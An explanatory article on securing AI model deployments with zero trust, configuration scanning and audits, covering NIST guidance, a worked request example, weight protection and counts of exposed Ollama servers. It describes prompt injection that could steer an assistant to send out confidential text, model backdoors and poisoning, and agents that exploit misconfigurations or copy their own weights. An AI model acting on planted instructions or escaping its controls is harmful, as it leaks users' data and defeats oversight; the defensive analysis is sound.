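# Zero trust and automated configuration scanning for AI model deployments

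## AI deployments and the practices that protect them

An AI model deployment is the machines, programs and data an organisation uses to make a trained model available to people or other software. These include the servers that run the model, the databases it draws on, and the passwords and keys that connect the parts. An intruder who reaches any of these can do harm without changing the model itself.

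Organisations use three practices to protect AI deployments. Zero trust is a security approach in which the system checks every request against policy, no matter where the request comes from. Automated configuration scanning compares a system's settings with rules for safe settings. The third practice, audits and penetration tests, adds human judgement. Auditors review whether stated controls exist and work, and testers try to break in with authorisation. All three come from general computer security.

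### The path of a request

A request starts at the client, the app, browser or other program on the user's side. The client often holds an API key, a secret string that identifies the account behind the request. A thief who copies the key can use the model at the owner's expense, an attack known as "LLMjacking". *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) lists both credential theft and LLMjacking among the attacks on serving infrastructure. A firewall does little to stop this, because the thief's requests arrive by the same route as the customer's. In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) built decoy AI services to record what intruders try. They treat services that require a key as a separate problem, in which the defender has to find out who holds a key and what that person does with it.

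The request next reaches the model gateway, a service in front of one or more models that authenticates, routes and logs requests. If a gateway gives access to many model providers through a single address, it needs credentials for each of them. An attacker who takes over the gateway can obtain those credentials and read the traffic. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a less direct attack, in which an attacker tampers with a widely used gateway library to place malicious code in the path of every request.

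The inference server, the program that loads a model and uses it to answer requests, sits behind the gateway. If it doesn't require a login, an intruder can use its expensive processors for free and, according to *Securing the AI Agent*, may be able to copy or corrupt the models. The server also keeps intermediate results of each conversation in memory to save work, so when several customers share a server, a leak between them can expose one customer's text to another.

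Many deployments also let the model use tools, which are functions or outside services such as a web search or a program that runs code. An intruder who controls a tool can use its permissions, and some workflow tools will run arbitrary code on the host machine. Data stores hold the documents and records that the model consults. Vector databases, a common type, store text in numerical form so that software can find passages similar to a question. Hammouchi and Lenzini set up their decoy vector database to catch anyone listing its collections, copying them out, or writing false entries into them. The false entries may do the most lasting damage, since the model will later treat them as source material.

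### What sits behind the path

Other parts of a deployment, such as weights storage, don't handle user requests directly. Weights storage holds the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere, outside the owner's access rules, and the owner cannot cancel the copy as it could a stolen key. Write access is also dangerous. TechInformed, reporting on supply chain guidance from the US National Security Agency and its allies, mentions malware inside weights or their metadata, which could reach every server that loads the file.

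Cluster management software decides which programs run on which machines. An intruder who controls it can start programs on the organisation's processors, stop other people's work, and often read the secrets that programs receive when they start.

Logs in an AI service may contain the full text of prompts and answers. They also help an intruder plan an attack. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) warns that stored network traffic can reveal a system's layout, and that the tool holding the access policies can show an attacker which accounts are worth stealing.

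The last things to protect are secrets, such as passwords, API keys and certificates. They belong in a dedicated store, but in practice copies end up in configuration files. If a web server accidentally exposes such a file, anyone who reads it learns which providers the organisation uses, obtains the keys to them and gets a partial map of its internal AI systems.

### Why a guarded edge fails

In the 1990s companies settled on the firewall as the main defence of a private network. A firewall sits at the network's boundary and separates an organisation's own computers from everything outside. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) repeats the usual comparison with a castle that has thick walls, a moat and one guarded gate, where anyone who gets past the gate can move freely. A boundary firewall does not stop an intruder who is already inside from spreading from the first machine to others, which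 security staff call lateral movement.

Some intruders get in with genuine passwords. Kindervag (2010), in *No More Chewy Centers*, describes Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a firm that supplied software for three large credit bureaus. His job gave him the clients' passwords. A criminal group offered him $60 for each credit report, and he set up a laptop to download reports automatically. He left the firm in 2000, but the downloads continued until 2002. The US government estimated that about 30,000 identities were stolen, with a direct loss of at least $2.7 million. The bureaus never discovered the theft; Ford Motor Credit, one of their customers, found it after reviewing its bills and hearing complaints from consumers. A stronger firewall would not have prevented the theft, because the passwords were valid.

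AI deployments are particularly exposed to this weakness. Hammouchi and Lenzini describe how developers of model-serving software often assume a trusted network and leave the operator to isolate the service. If the operator forgets, the service is open to the internet, and even an isolated service is open to everyone inside the network, including an intruder who got in through an unrelated machine.

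Defenders may also have very little time to react. Google's M-Trends report for 2026, as summarised in SiliconANGLE's *Google rolls out new Security Operations agents, Wiz integrations* (2026), found that the time between a first intrusion and the handover to a second attacker had fallen from eight hours to 22 seconds in three years. That figure does not show how fast attackers move through a network. Still, no security team can evict an intruder by hand in 22 seconds, so any check meant to stop the second attacker has to be in place beforehand.

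### From the Jericho Forum to NIST

Objections to the castle model are older than the term zero trust. Spencer and Pizio (2023), in *The de-perimeterisation of information security*, trace them to the Jericho Forum, a group founded by senior security managers at large corporations that lasted from 2003 to 2013. Its members argued that remote work, business partnerships and constant connection had already made the network boundary porous. In its *Commandments* of May 2007, the forum held that an asset is easier to protect when the protection is closer to it, and that every device must be able to maintain its security policy on an untrusted network. The forum thought firewalls could still provide basic protection and did not call for their removal. Spencer and Pizio add that defenders of the perimeter were less naive than later accounts suggested.

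John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, named the idea "zero trust" in 2010. His report set out three rules: secure access to every resource wherever it is, give people only the access they need and enforce that limit strictly, and inspect and log all traffic. He also objected to the word "trust" because a network device can't verify from a data packet alone whether the sender listed in it is the real one.

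Google turned the idea into a working system for its own staff. An introductory web page on the project, *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, dates its start to Operation Aurora, a sophisticated attack in 2009. The result, BeyondCorp, removed the privileged internal network and put company applications on the public internet behind a common access proxy. Ward and Beyer follow one engineer who opens a code-review tool:

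1. The laptop sends its request to the proxy, together with a certificate that identifies the device.
2. The proxy does not recognise the user and redirects the engineer to a sign-on system, which takes a password and a second proof of identity and issues a short-lived token.
3. An access control engine checks that the user belongs to the engineering group, that the laptop is a managed device in good standing, and that both have a high enough trust level.
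4. If every check passes, the proxy forwards the request. One failure is enough for a refusal.

Under Google's BeyondCorp, an engineer's access does not depend on whether they are in a Google office or a coffee shop. Google moved the company over slowly, assigning devices to the new network only after a 30-day trial with the new rules in force. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) proposes a successor that controls individual actions by people and AI agents, whereas BeyondCorp mainly controlled access to applications.

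In August 2020, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Special Publication 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture*, which gave the field a common vocabulary. It is guidance for security architects and describes no particular product. NIST later worked with 24 collaborators to build examples from commercial products, and *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) documents 19 of these examples.

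### NIST's definition and its seven tenets

Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a set of concepts for reducing uncertainty in enforcing "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the defender regards as compromised. Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. Zero trust differs from ordinary access control in that the designer plans as if an attacker were already inside the network.

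Seven tenets follow, here in plain words:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource that needs protection.
2. The organisation secures all communication, and a place on the internal network earns a request nothing.
3. Access covers one resource for one session, with the least privilege that will do the job.
4. A policy that can change with circumstances governs access. It takes in the identity of the requester and the state of the device or program, and may also consider behaviour, time and location.
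5. The organisation monitors the security of all its devices and software, and may refuse connections from those with known flaws.
6. Authentication (who is asking?) and authorisation (may they?) come before access, and the system can repeat both while the connection lasts.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its systems and traffic, and uses it to improve its policies.

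Rose and colleagues call these tenets an ideal and expect most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter defences. They apply the tenets to work within an organisation or with its partners, but not to anonymous public services, because an organisation cannot dictate the state of a stranger's computer. The tenets therefore do not cover public access to a chatbot without accounts, although the systems behind the chatbot can still follow them.

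The policy decision point determines whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point in the request's path carries out that decision. NIST divides the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which signals the enforcement point to open or close the connection.

NIST calls the area past the enforcement point the implicit trust zone. Rose and colleagues compare it to an airport terminal, where passengers who have passed through security mix freely with staff and crew, and everyone is considered trusted. The checkpoint can do nothing more about a person who has passed it, so NIST advises moving checkpoints closer to the resources and making the zone behind each one as small as possible.

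The model gateway is the natural enforcement point in an AI deployment. If it is the only one, the inference server, vector database and weights storage all share one trusted zone, and an intruder who gets into any of them has a way to reach the others. NIST accepts a single gateway in front of a group of resources, mainly for older systems that cannot work with their own gateways, but notes that it may not protect each resource individually.

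Most requests behind the gateway come from software, so further checkpoints need a way to tell programs apart. NIST's term "subject" covers applications as well as people. An organisation can issue each running program a workload identity, a cryptographic identity that belongs to the program rather than to a person. Two programs can then connect over mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both ends prove their identity with certificates. The weights storage can accept connections from the inference server and refuse them from a notebook, even if both run on the same network.

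The policy engine may approve a request only if it meets every item on a list, or it may calculate a score and compare it with a threshold. It may evaluate each request alone or consider the requester's recent history. NIST prefers using history and gives the example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. If the same account requests more than 100, an engine that uses history can raise an alarm, while one that evaluates each request alone may not detect a problem because the officer has permission to read every record.

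### Per request or per session

NIST's definition of zero trust is not quite consistent with its third tenet. Under the definition, access decisions are "per-request", but under the third tenet, access is granted per session. Rose and colleagues concede that the requester may have been evaluated only "sometime recently" and not directly before the session or transaction. They add that approval for one resource must not automatically give access to another.

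Checking access on every request rather than once per session matters a good deal for model weights, because a thief may need only one session to copy them. Suppose the security team finds malware on a researcher's laptop ten minutes after she opens a session with the weights storage. If the system checks every request, her next one fails once the policy engine receives this information, whereas with a check per session the transfer may continue until something triggers a new check. Rose and colleagues leave the triggers to the organisation's policy and suggest several, including elapsed time, a request for a new resource, and unusual activity.

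NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2022), an early draft of the guide with the worked examples, offers a way to reconcile the two. It describes a system that evaluates each access request, creates a secure session if the request meets the policy, and continues to assess risk during the session. On this reading, a "request" is a request to open a session. BeyondCorp was stricter because its engine repeated the authorisation check on every request, while the short-lived token carried the user's sign-on from one request to the next.

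Both designs fit NIST's text, so a buyer or auditor cannot tell from the label "zero trust" how old an approval may be when someone uses it. They have to ask how long a sign-on lasts, how often the system repeats the authorisation, and how quickly a withdrawn permission takes effect.

### Four kinds of check

Zero trust governs requests as they arrive. Organisations also inspect the systems themselves, and they do so in four ways that people often confuse.

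| Check | Question it answers | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration scanning | Do the settings match the rules for safe settings? | A vector database accepts connections without a login |
| Vulnerability scanning | Does the installed software have publicly known flaws? | An inference server runs an old version with a flaw that its developer has since fixed |
| Audit | Do the stated controls exist and operate, judged against a standard? | Policy requires a review of access rights every quarter, and nobody has held one this year |
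| Penetration test | Can an attacker get in, and how far? | A tester finds a key in a notebook and uses it to reach the weights storage |

The open database in the first row is a misconfiguration, a setting that leaves a system exposed even if its software has no flaws. A vulnerability scanner that only compares version numbers with a list of known flaws would miss it. A correctly configured server can still run software that an attacker knows how to exploit.

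Scanners are cheap enough to run every day, but they find only problems covered by their rules, on machines included in the scan. Audits can cover things scanners can't detect, such as whether anyone acts on the alerts, but their value depends on the standard used and whether the evidence is presented honestly. A penetration test can show how several small faults combine into a serious one. If the testers fail to get in, the result is harder to interpret because they have limited time and test only the systems the client has agreed to.

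The results of these checks can also inform access decisions. Rose and colleagues describe a "continuous diagnostics and mitigation" system that gathers the state of each device, including missing patches, unapproved software and known vulnerabilities, and passes it to the policy engine. The engine can then deny access to a machine that recently failed a scan. The policy engine also needs inspection, because an administrator's mistake in its rules can expose resources that should be restricted. Rose and colleagues want every change to its configuration logged and open to audit.

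### Threats outside these checks

These checks all cover access to systems and their condition, not the content of a model's answers. If an authorised user asks a model for help with a fraud and the model complies, every check can still pass, because the user's identity is genuine, the policy permits the request and the settings are safe.

Training data can cause similar problems. TechInformed's account of the supply chain guidance lists poisoned data, hidden backdoors and the extraction of training data from a finished model. An organisation may bring in poisoned data or a backdoor with a model it obtained legitimately, and a user with ordinary access may be able to attempt extraction through ordinary questions. Signatures and checksums can prove that a file has not changed since its publisher released it, but they will not detect a backdoor that was already there.

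Zero trust offers more protection against stolen credentials, though it does not remove the threat. Rose and colleagues expect it to stop a compromised account from reaching resources outside its permissions. An attacker can still do whatever the account's owner could do within those permissions, unless the behaviour is unusual enough to trigger an alarm.

Prompt injection is text planted in a model's input that makes it follow someone else's instructions. The text may be in a web page or an email that the model is authorized to read. The attacker needs no credentials, because the model passes access checks as a legitimate program using its own identity. Rose and colleagues described a similar risk in 2020, warning that an attacker might trick an automated security agent into performing a task the attacker was not authorized to perform. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI)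 has since published countermeasures against hidden instructions, but, as The Decoder reported, it cautions that "there is no single bullet proof solution".

Zero trust can limit the damage when a planted message misleads an AI assistant. *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the BSI, recommends restricting the access rights of language model systems and keeping critical decisions under human supervision. An assistant that can read only one mailbox and cannot send anything is of little use for stealing data, even if it has been thoroughly misled, but it can still give its user a false summary of the mail.

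## The 2024 joint guidance applied to one request

In April 2024 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* jointly with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and the national cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The eleven-page guidance is for organisations that run AI systems, and most of its measures would be familiar to anyone who has secured an ordinary server.

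### Readers and recommendations

The guidance is for organisations that run an AI system developed by somebody else on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially where the data is valuable and the attackers are capable. It does not cover organisations that only use a model on its provider's servers. Separate guidelines from 2023 cover the design and training of models for developers. In its press release, NSA (2024) named only defence contractors and the owners of National Security Systems (US government systems for military, intelligence and classified work) as intended readers. CISA's accompanying notice, *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*, encourages organisations to apply the advice where it fits.

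Zero trust comes up twice in the guidance. The agencies recommend applying it to the architecture to manage risks "to and from the AI system", since an intruder who controls the system may use it to reach the rest of the network. They also recommend planning as if a breach is inevitable or has already happened. In practice, this means being able to block a suspected user immediately, or to cut every inbound connection to the models in a major incident. The agencies refer readers to earlier NSA and CISA publications on zero trust for the design itself.

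The agencies advise continuously scanning models and the systems that host them for signs of tampering. This is narrower than configuration scanning. If an administrator installs a database that requires no login on the first day, a scan that looks for changes will find nothing wrong, because nobody has tampered with it. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies give advice on safe settings, covering firewalls, isolated containers and patches, but they do not ask for automatic checks of settings against rules.

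In two sentences, the guidance advises having outside experts audit and penetration-test systems that are ready to deploy, because they may find weaknesses that staff have overlooked. The agencies set no interval and name no audit standard. An organisation could follow this advice fully by testing once before launch, although settings drift afterwards. The agencies do ask for a new evaluation, including security tests, whenever the organisation changes model versions. They expect the recommended steps to reduce risk significantly but report no measurements of the effect.

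### Later guidance

The agencies do not appear to have revised or replaced the 2024 guidance. NSA's list of its AI announcements up to June 2026 includes companion guidance on data security and on AI in industrial equipment, but no new edition. According to TechInformed, the supply chain guidance still refers readers to the 2024 text. Some of the same agencies have also advised on AI agents, systems in which a model takes actions as well as answering questions. Security on Screen's *NSA joins the ASD’s ACSC and others to release guidance* reports that they recommend introducing agents in small steps and maintaining human oversight.

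The newest related document is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published in October 2026. The agencies use "super intelligence" here to mean the most advanced AI systems. The ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents with little human supervision, though the agencies say some may also suit organisations that deploy such agents. The agencies treat zero trust and least privilege as established groundwork.

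The 2024 guidance covers malicious outsiders and insiders, whereas the 2026 practices cover AI systems that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take. NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", so an agent may soon find an open port that no human attacker has found.

### A request to a company's own model

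The 2024 guidance lists measures without showing how they work together. Two NIST publications give more detail. *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023), Special Publication 800-207A, describes the checks for software made of many small services that call each other over a network. It is a companion to the publication that defines zero trust. Special Publication 1800-35 is NIST's guide to the 19 laboratory examples. A model service has the same kinds of parts as the systems in these publications, although neither was written for AI.

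In this invented example, an insurance company runs a downloaded model on its own servers. A claims analyst asks the company's internal assistant what was agreed with a repair garage about late invoices. The assistant finds the relevant contract, passes the text to the model and returns an answer.

| Step | What the system verifies | Where the check happens | What a failed check stops |
|---|---|---|---|
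| Login | The analyst's password and second proof of identity, and the state of her laptop | Sign-on service and policy decision point | A thief who has only her password |
| Token | Signature and expiry time | Each service that receives the token | A forged or expired token |
| Gateway policy | Her right to use this model in this way | Model gateway | An employee without permission for the model |
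| Mutual TLS | The certificates of both programs | Both ends of each internal connection | An unknown program elsewhere on the network |
| Workload identity | The calling program's right to make this call | The receiving service's enforcement point | A known program that calls a service it does not need |
| Retrieval | Her right to read each document | Document store | Confidential text on its way to the model |
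| Logging | Patterns across many requests | Monitoring system and security staff | Nothing immediately, but an alarm can lead to a block |

### Login and token

Both the 2024 guidance and Chandramouli and Butcher call for a login method that resists phishing, such as a hardware key that will not work on a fake sign-in page. Chandramouli and Butcher consider it impractical at scale for every service behind the login to ask the analyst to prove her identity again. They recommend a short-lived credential from the sign-on service, which the system exchanges for an internal token.

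A common format is the JSON Web Token, a short text that identifies the user and may list her rights, followed by a digital signature. Each service can verify the signature itself, without contacting the sign-on service. The software has to verify the token as well as decode it, because decoding only makes the text readable, and anyone can write a token that names the chief executive as its owner.

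The token's short life limits what a thief can do with it. Suppose tokens last 15 minutes and the alternative is an API key that lasts a year. A stolen token is then usable for at most 1/35,040 of the key's life. That fraction doesn't measure damage, because a thief can ask many questions in 15 minutes, and one who controls the analyst's laptop can wait for the next token. But her software has to renew the token 32 times in an eight-hour day, and the company can check the state of the laptop at each renewal.

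Two of NIST's first three laboratory examples did something similar. One used Okta and Ivanti products for access decisions, and the other used Microsoft's. Both verified the user and the requesting device, repeated these checks during the session, and eventually ended the session if a check failed. Neither verified the identity or condition of the machine hosting the resource. With that design, the insurance company would check the analyst's laptop but not the inference server.

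### The gateway's policy

When the request reaches the model gateway, the token has already identified the user. The gateway applies the policy on what she may do. The insurer might let claims analysts query the assistant but let only a small engineering team change the model.

According to Chandramouli and Butcher, any such enforcement point must meet three conditions: no request can bypass it, others can verify that it works, and it is independent of the application's code. An AI deployment can easily break the first condition. If data scientists can reach the inference server directly from their notebooks, the gateway's policy does not apply to them, or to an intruder who has taken over a notebook. The third condition prevents a bug in the assistant from switching off the access check, because the check runs in a separate program.

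### Connections between programs

The gateway next has to contact the inference server and the document store. In the design that Chandramouli and Butcher describe, a small program called a sidecar proxy sits beside each service and intercepts all its traffic. A connection over mutual TLS then works roughly as follows:

1. The gateway's proxy contacts the inference server's proxy, and each sends the other its certificate.
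2. Each proxy checks that an authority the company trusts has signed the certificate, that it has not expired, and that the other side holds the matching private key.
3. The two agree on keys to encrypt the connection.
4. The proxy at the inference server reads the caller's identity from the certificate and checks whether policy allows the call.

The identity in step 4 is the workload identity. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a widely known format that gives each program a unique name, usually carried in a standard certificate. Chandramouli and Butcher give an example of a policy that uses such names to let one service call another only on a single port, only to read, and only at one path. The insurer could use the same kind of rule to let the gateway request answers from the inference server but not make it load a different model.

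Older rules identify programs by network address. This works badly when programs move between machines, and equipment such as a load balancer can hide the caller's address. A rule based on identity stays valid after a move, and a person can read it and notice a mistake. Chandramouli and Butcher still keep network rules as a second layer, because regulations sometimes require them and a system may need to consider where a resource is located. They recommend combining broad firewall rules that rarely change with detailed identity rules that can change often.

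With mutual TLS, the programs' proxies verify each other when they open a connection, not each time a question is sent. Chandramouli and Butcher would prefer verification for every question in an ideal system, but judge the effect on response times too disruptive. The connection can last no longer than the certificate, and the limit may be as short as 15 to 30 minutes. If the security team withdraws a program's identity just after it connects, the connection may stay open until that limit unless something closes it.

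The user's token has a similar weakness. A service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept an unexpired token from an analyst the company dismissed five minutes ago. With 15-minute tokens, the company has to decide which resources justify an extra call to the policy decision point on each request. Medical files might justify it even if ordinary contracts do not.

An intruder who takes over the gateway is harder to contain, because the other services will accept the gateway's genuine identity. The rules on individual calls still limit what the intruder can reach. If the document store also requires a valid user token, the intruder can retrieve documents only on behalf of users whose tokens are passing through the gateway.

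A certificate also does not prove which software a machine is running. That requires attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware. Apple's Private Cloud Compute gives this evidence to the user's device. The cryptography behind certificates also needs attention. In December 2026, NSA (2026) advised owners and suppliers of National Security Systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

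NIST left connections between programs out of scope in at least five of its 19 examples. It included them in the 13 examples in the last phase, with scenarios for calls within the organisation's own buildings, from there to the cloud, within the cloud, and between containers.

### Documents under the user's rights

The assistant now searches for the garage's contract. The search program needs broad access to index the company's documents, but it should not use that access when it answers an individual. If it does, the analyst could ask about a colleague's salary and receive an answer from a personnel file she isn't allowed to open. The document store therefore has to check her rights to each document before any text goes to the model. Once a passage is in the prompt, the model may repeat it even if instructed to keep it secret, so such an instruction is not an access control.

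Chandramouli and Butcher's general rule is that each time one service calls another, the system must confirm that the user behind the call is authorized to act on the requested resource. The 2024 guidance is less helpful here because its advice on proprietary data covers training and fine-tuning, not documents that a model uses while answering.

The closest worked examples are NIST's scenarios for data with different levels of sensitivity. The amount of data a person can see depends on her identity in one scenario, and on whether she uses a company device or her own in another. A request for more sensitive data can trigger a second proof of identity, or the company can grant access for a limited time. Another scenario blocks access to the public internet during a session with highly sensitive data.

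NIST wrote these scenarios for people who open files, but they also apply to an assistant. If the contract contained a planted instruction to send its contents to an outside address, blocking the assistant's internet access while it handles confidential text would stop that transfer, even if the model followed the instruction. An assistant that can also send emails or approve payments needs checks on each action, which is the subject of Google's Beyond Zero.

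A vector database usually holds copies of passages from the original documents, and the permissions on those copies can be out of date. If the legal department restricts a contract on Monday and the database updates its permissions on Friday, until then the assistant can reveal the contract to users who no longer have access to it. The search program can avoid this by checking the user's current rights in the original document store, but this requires more calls.

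### Logs and what other systems can learn from them

NSA and its partners advise recording inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, with automatic alerts. They also recommend backups that nobody can alter, especially for logs. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend monitoring each user's request together with every internal call that follows. With such a record, the insurer can confirm that the analyst's question led to one search, two documents and one answer, and can spot an extra call to the weights storage.

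Such records can also help a company write its access rules. Many organisations do not know which of their programs legitimately need to communicate. Chandramouli and Butcher suggest observing the calls that programs make today, writing rules that allow those calls, and refusing the rest. Staff should review the observed calls before approving them, since the record will also include calls made by any intruder who is already active.

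Information from monitoring is useful only if it reaches the component that makes the access decision. NIST found that organisations often have several policy decision points that do not share information. One may record that a device is unsafe while another records that its user is behaving suspiciously, and neither can combine the two. In one laboratory example, Forescout's software could pull warnings about devices from Microsoft's management software but could not send its own warnings back. At the insurer, a similar gap could let the gateway accept requests from a laptop that another system has already marked as infected.

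### What the checks cost

The checks can delay each answer by too little for the analyst to notice. For example, if verifying the token, applying the gateway's policy and checking the analyst's rights to documents take 5 milliseconds each, together they add 15 milliseconds to an answer that takes 2 seconds, or 0.75%.

The total delay depends on how many internal calls a question triggers. If the assistant makes 20 calls one after another, each with three such checks, the delay grows to 300 milliseconds, or 15% of the same 2 seconds. This helps explain why Chandramouli and Butcher accept mutual TLS once per connection. If opening a connection takes 10 milliseconds and the connection carries 1,000 requests, it adds an average of 0.01 milliseconds per request. These figures are illustrative, and a company would need to measure its own system.

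For many organisations, the preparation will be a greater burden than the delay. NIST reports that organisations often lack a full inventory of their systems, clear definitions of staff roles, or knowledge of which programs exchange data. Without these, nobody can write a precise access policy. The insurer has to decide what a claims analyst may read before a gateway can enforce that decision.

Products from different suppliers may also fail to work together. NIST used only the connections that its 24 collaborators already offered. One example, which used Zscaler's software to make access decisions, had no product to protect users' devices because none of the collaborators involved supplied one that could connect to that software. NIST advises buyers to choose components that integrate with each other from the start. This is easier for a new AI deployment than for one that has to fit into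 twenty years of existing systems.

### Access to the weights

The analyst's request does not need access to the stored weights, because the inference server loaded them into memory when it started, so her token should not give her access to the weights storage. Engineers and the inference server need that access, and the 2024 guidance sets stricter rules for them.

NSA and its partners recommend limiting access to a small group of privileged users under two-person control. An engineer who wants to export the weights would then need a second authorised person to take part. A company could hardly apply this rule every time an inference server restarts, since restarts may happen automatically at night. It could instead let the server load the weights under its workload identity and require two people for any copy that leaves the protected area.

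The agencies also advise "aggressively" isolating the storage, for instance in a separate, highly restricted part of the network. They recommend encrypting the weights and keeping the keys in a hardware security module, a device built to use keys without revealing them, so that a thief who copies the encrypted file cannot use it without the module. They also recommend switching off hardware connections that the storage does not need and protecting against side-channel leaks, such as those through the electromagnetic signals a machine gives off.

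An ordinary inference server has to decrypt stored weights to use them, so an intruder who controls the server may be able to read them from memory despite the encryption. Short-lived tokens do not help much either. If the weights take up 500 gigabytes and the server has an outgoing connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying them all takes 400 seconds, less than half the life of a 15-minute token.

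Limits on outgoing data address this problem. If the company restricts the same server to 10 megabits per second, the copy takes about 4.6 days. The server could still send roughly 300 text answers of 4 kilobytes every second, so a text service would lose little. A service that produces video would need a much higher limit. These numbers are again illustrative, and the extra time helps only if someone is watching for a long, steady transfer.

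NIST, NSA and CISA cover outgoing connections in more detail than the 2024 guidance. They recommend a strict list of permitted destinations where possible, and a monitored gateway for any network access an agent needs. They also advise organisations to map the channels through which someone, or the agent itself, could copy the weights or run the model without supervision. Chandramouli and Butcher describe a suitable component, the egress gateway, which controls and logs traffic leaving a group of services. It can allow or block traffic based on workload identity, so the program that fetches software updates can reach the internet while the inference server cannot.

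By comparison, RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a catalogue of controls from the US research organisation, concentrates on storage and access. Its entries on weights in deployed systems call for role-based access, storage on secure servers instead of local devices, and hardware-supported encryption in storage and in transit. None of those entries limits the volume of outgoing data, so a company that followed them could still leave a compromised inference server able to send data out quickly.

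### Requests that pass every check

If the claims analyst asks the assistant for a letter that would trick customers into revealing their bank details, every check in the table can pass. The logs record her request accurately, and the model may write the letter.

In the 2024 guidance, NSA and its partners recommend validating and cleaning all input to catch harmful input such as prompt injection. They also advise watching for repeated or very frequent inputs. A filter may recognise a crude request for a fraudulent letter, but it will have more trouble with a polite request for a letter about updated payment details, which an honest analyst might also need.

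A similar problem arises when customers use permitted questions to copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. In a joint advisory published in September 2026, NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and three other companies of doing this. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

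Some of this access came through premium subscriptions that the companies bought in bulk and shared among teams of developers. Other requests went through resellers and proxy services that hid users' locations. Two-person control and isolated storage would not have prevented any of it, because the weights never left the provider's systems. A provider can look for suspicious patterns across many accounts, but NSA, CISA and FBI report that the companies spread their requests over several providers and routes to avoid detection at any single point.

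## Ollama and Ray: model servers without a login

Thousands of model servers on the internet have no login, token check or gateway like the ones the claims analyst's request passed through to reach the insurer's model. The best-documented cases involve two programs, Ollama and Ray. Ollama runs language models on a person's or company's own hardware and has no built-in login. Ray spreads AI work over many machines, and for years it had no login. The developers of both programs assumed that strangers would be unable to connect.

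### One changed setting

By default, Ollama accepts connections only at 127.0.0.1, an address every computer reserves for connecting to itself, so only programs on the same machine can reach it. *Silent Brothers*, a study by a security company's research team, SentinelLABS, reports that the owner can open the server to every network the machine is connected to by changing that one address to 0.0.0.0.

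People usually change the setting for a harmless reason. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* describes developers and hobbyists who want to use the model from a second computer. If the machine has a public address and no firewall blocks the connection, anyone else can use the model too. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, add that containers and port forwarding can expose a service whose owner believes it is local. Containers may also explain why sources disagree about the default. Cyera's security advisory *Bleeding Llama* (2026) says Ollama listens on all networks by default, and a program inside a container has to accept outside connections to be useful.

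A stranger who reaches an open Ollama server can list its models and query them at the owner's expense. They can also copy models off the server, delete them, or download new ones until the disk is full. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a 2026 blog post, describes a test deletion on the author's own server, where Ollama removed the model without requiring credentials. A stranger can also create a model with their own instructions, and people who rely on the server could then get altered answers without noticing.

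Over 48% of the hosts that SentinelLABS observed advertised models that can use tools as well as generate text. SentinelLABS considers the combination of tools, an open network and no login the most severe risk it found.

### Seven counts of Ollama servers

Most teams counting Ollama servers used search engines such as Shodan, FOFA and Censys, which connect to public addresses and store the replies. Cisco searched Shodan for Ollama's name and usual port, then sent each server a small test question. A correct answer meant the server took questions without a login. Hou and colleagues searched FOFA for 15 programs used to run or operate language models. They tested samples of 13 and left out the other two, which have no standard interface to compare. SentinelLABS and Censys scanned repeatedly for 293 days.

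In *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, Marr, an engineer at the security company Intruder, instead searched public logs of the certificates that websites obtain for hosts whose names began with "ai", "llm" or the name of a popular AI tool. He then sent "Hello" to the Ollama servers that listed a model.

| Source | Date | What the team counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | Ollama services in FOFA's index | 155,423, among 320,102 services of all 15 kinds |
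| Cisco | September 2025 | Ollama servers found through Shodan | 1,139, of which 214 answered with a live model |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | Ollama hosts seen at least once | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Ollama servers open without a login | 12,269 |
| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | April 2026 | Ollama servers in Shodan's index | Over 25,000 |
| Cyera | May 2026 | Ollama servers facing the internet | About 300,000 |
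| Marr | Undated | Ollama servers found by name | Over 5,200, of which 1,652 answered |

These numbers are weak evidence of a trend. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* compares its 25,000 with Cisco's 1,139 and calls the 22-fold increase worrying, even after allowing that Shodan has become better at recognising Ollama. But Cisco's count was never close to the total, since Hou and colleagues had found 155,423 services five months earlier. Cisco also limited its Shodan search to Ollama's usual port, a restriction the later search didn't have.

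SentinelLABS's total of 175,108 hosts includes every host it saw in 293 days, so the number online on any one day was probably far lower. About 36% of the hosts, some 63,000, appeared exactly once and supplied less than 1% of the 7.23 million observations. Another 13%, about 23,000, each appeared more than 100 times and produced nearly 76% of the observations. Home internet connections can also change address, so a count by address can include the same computer twice.

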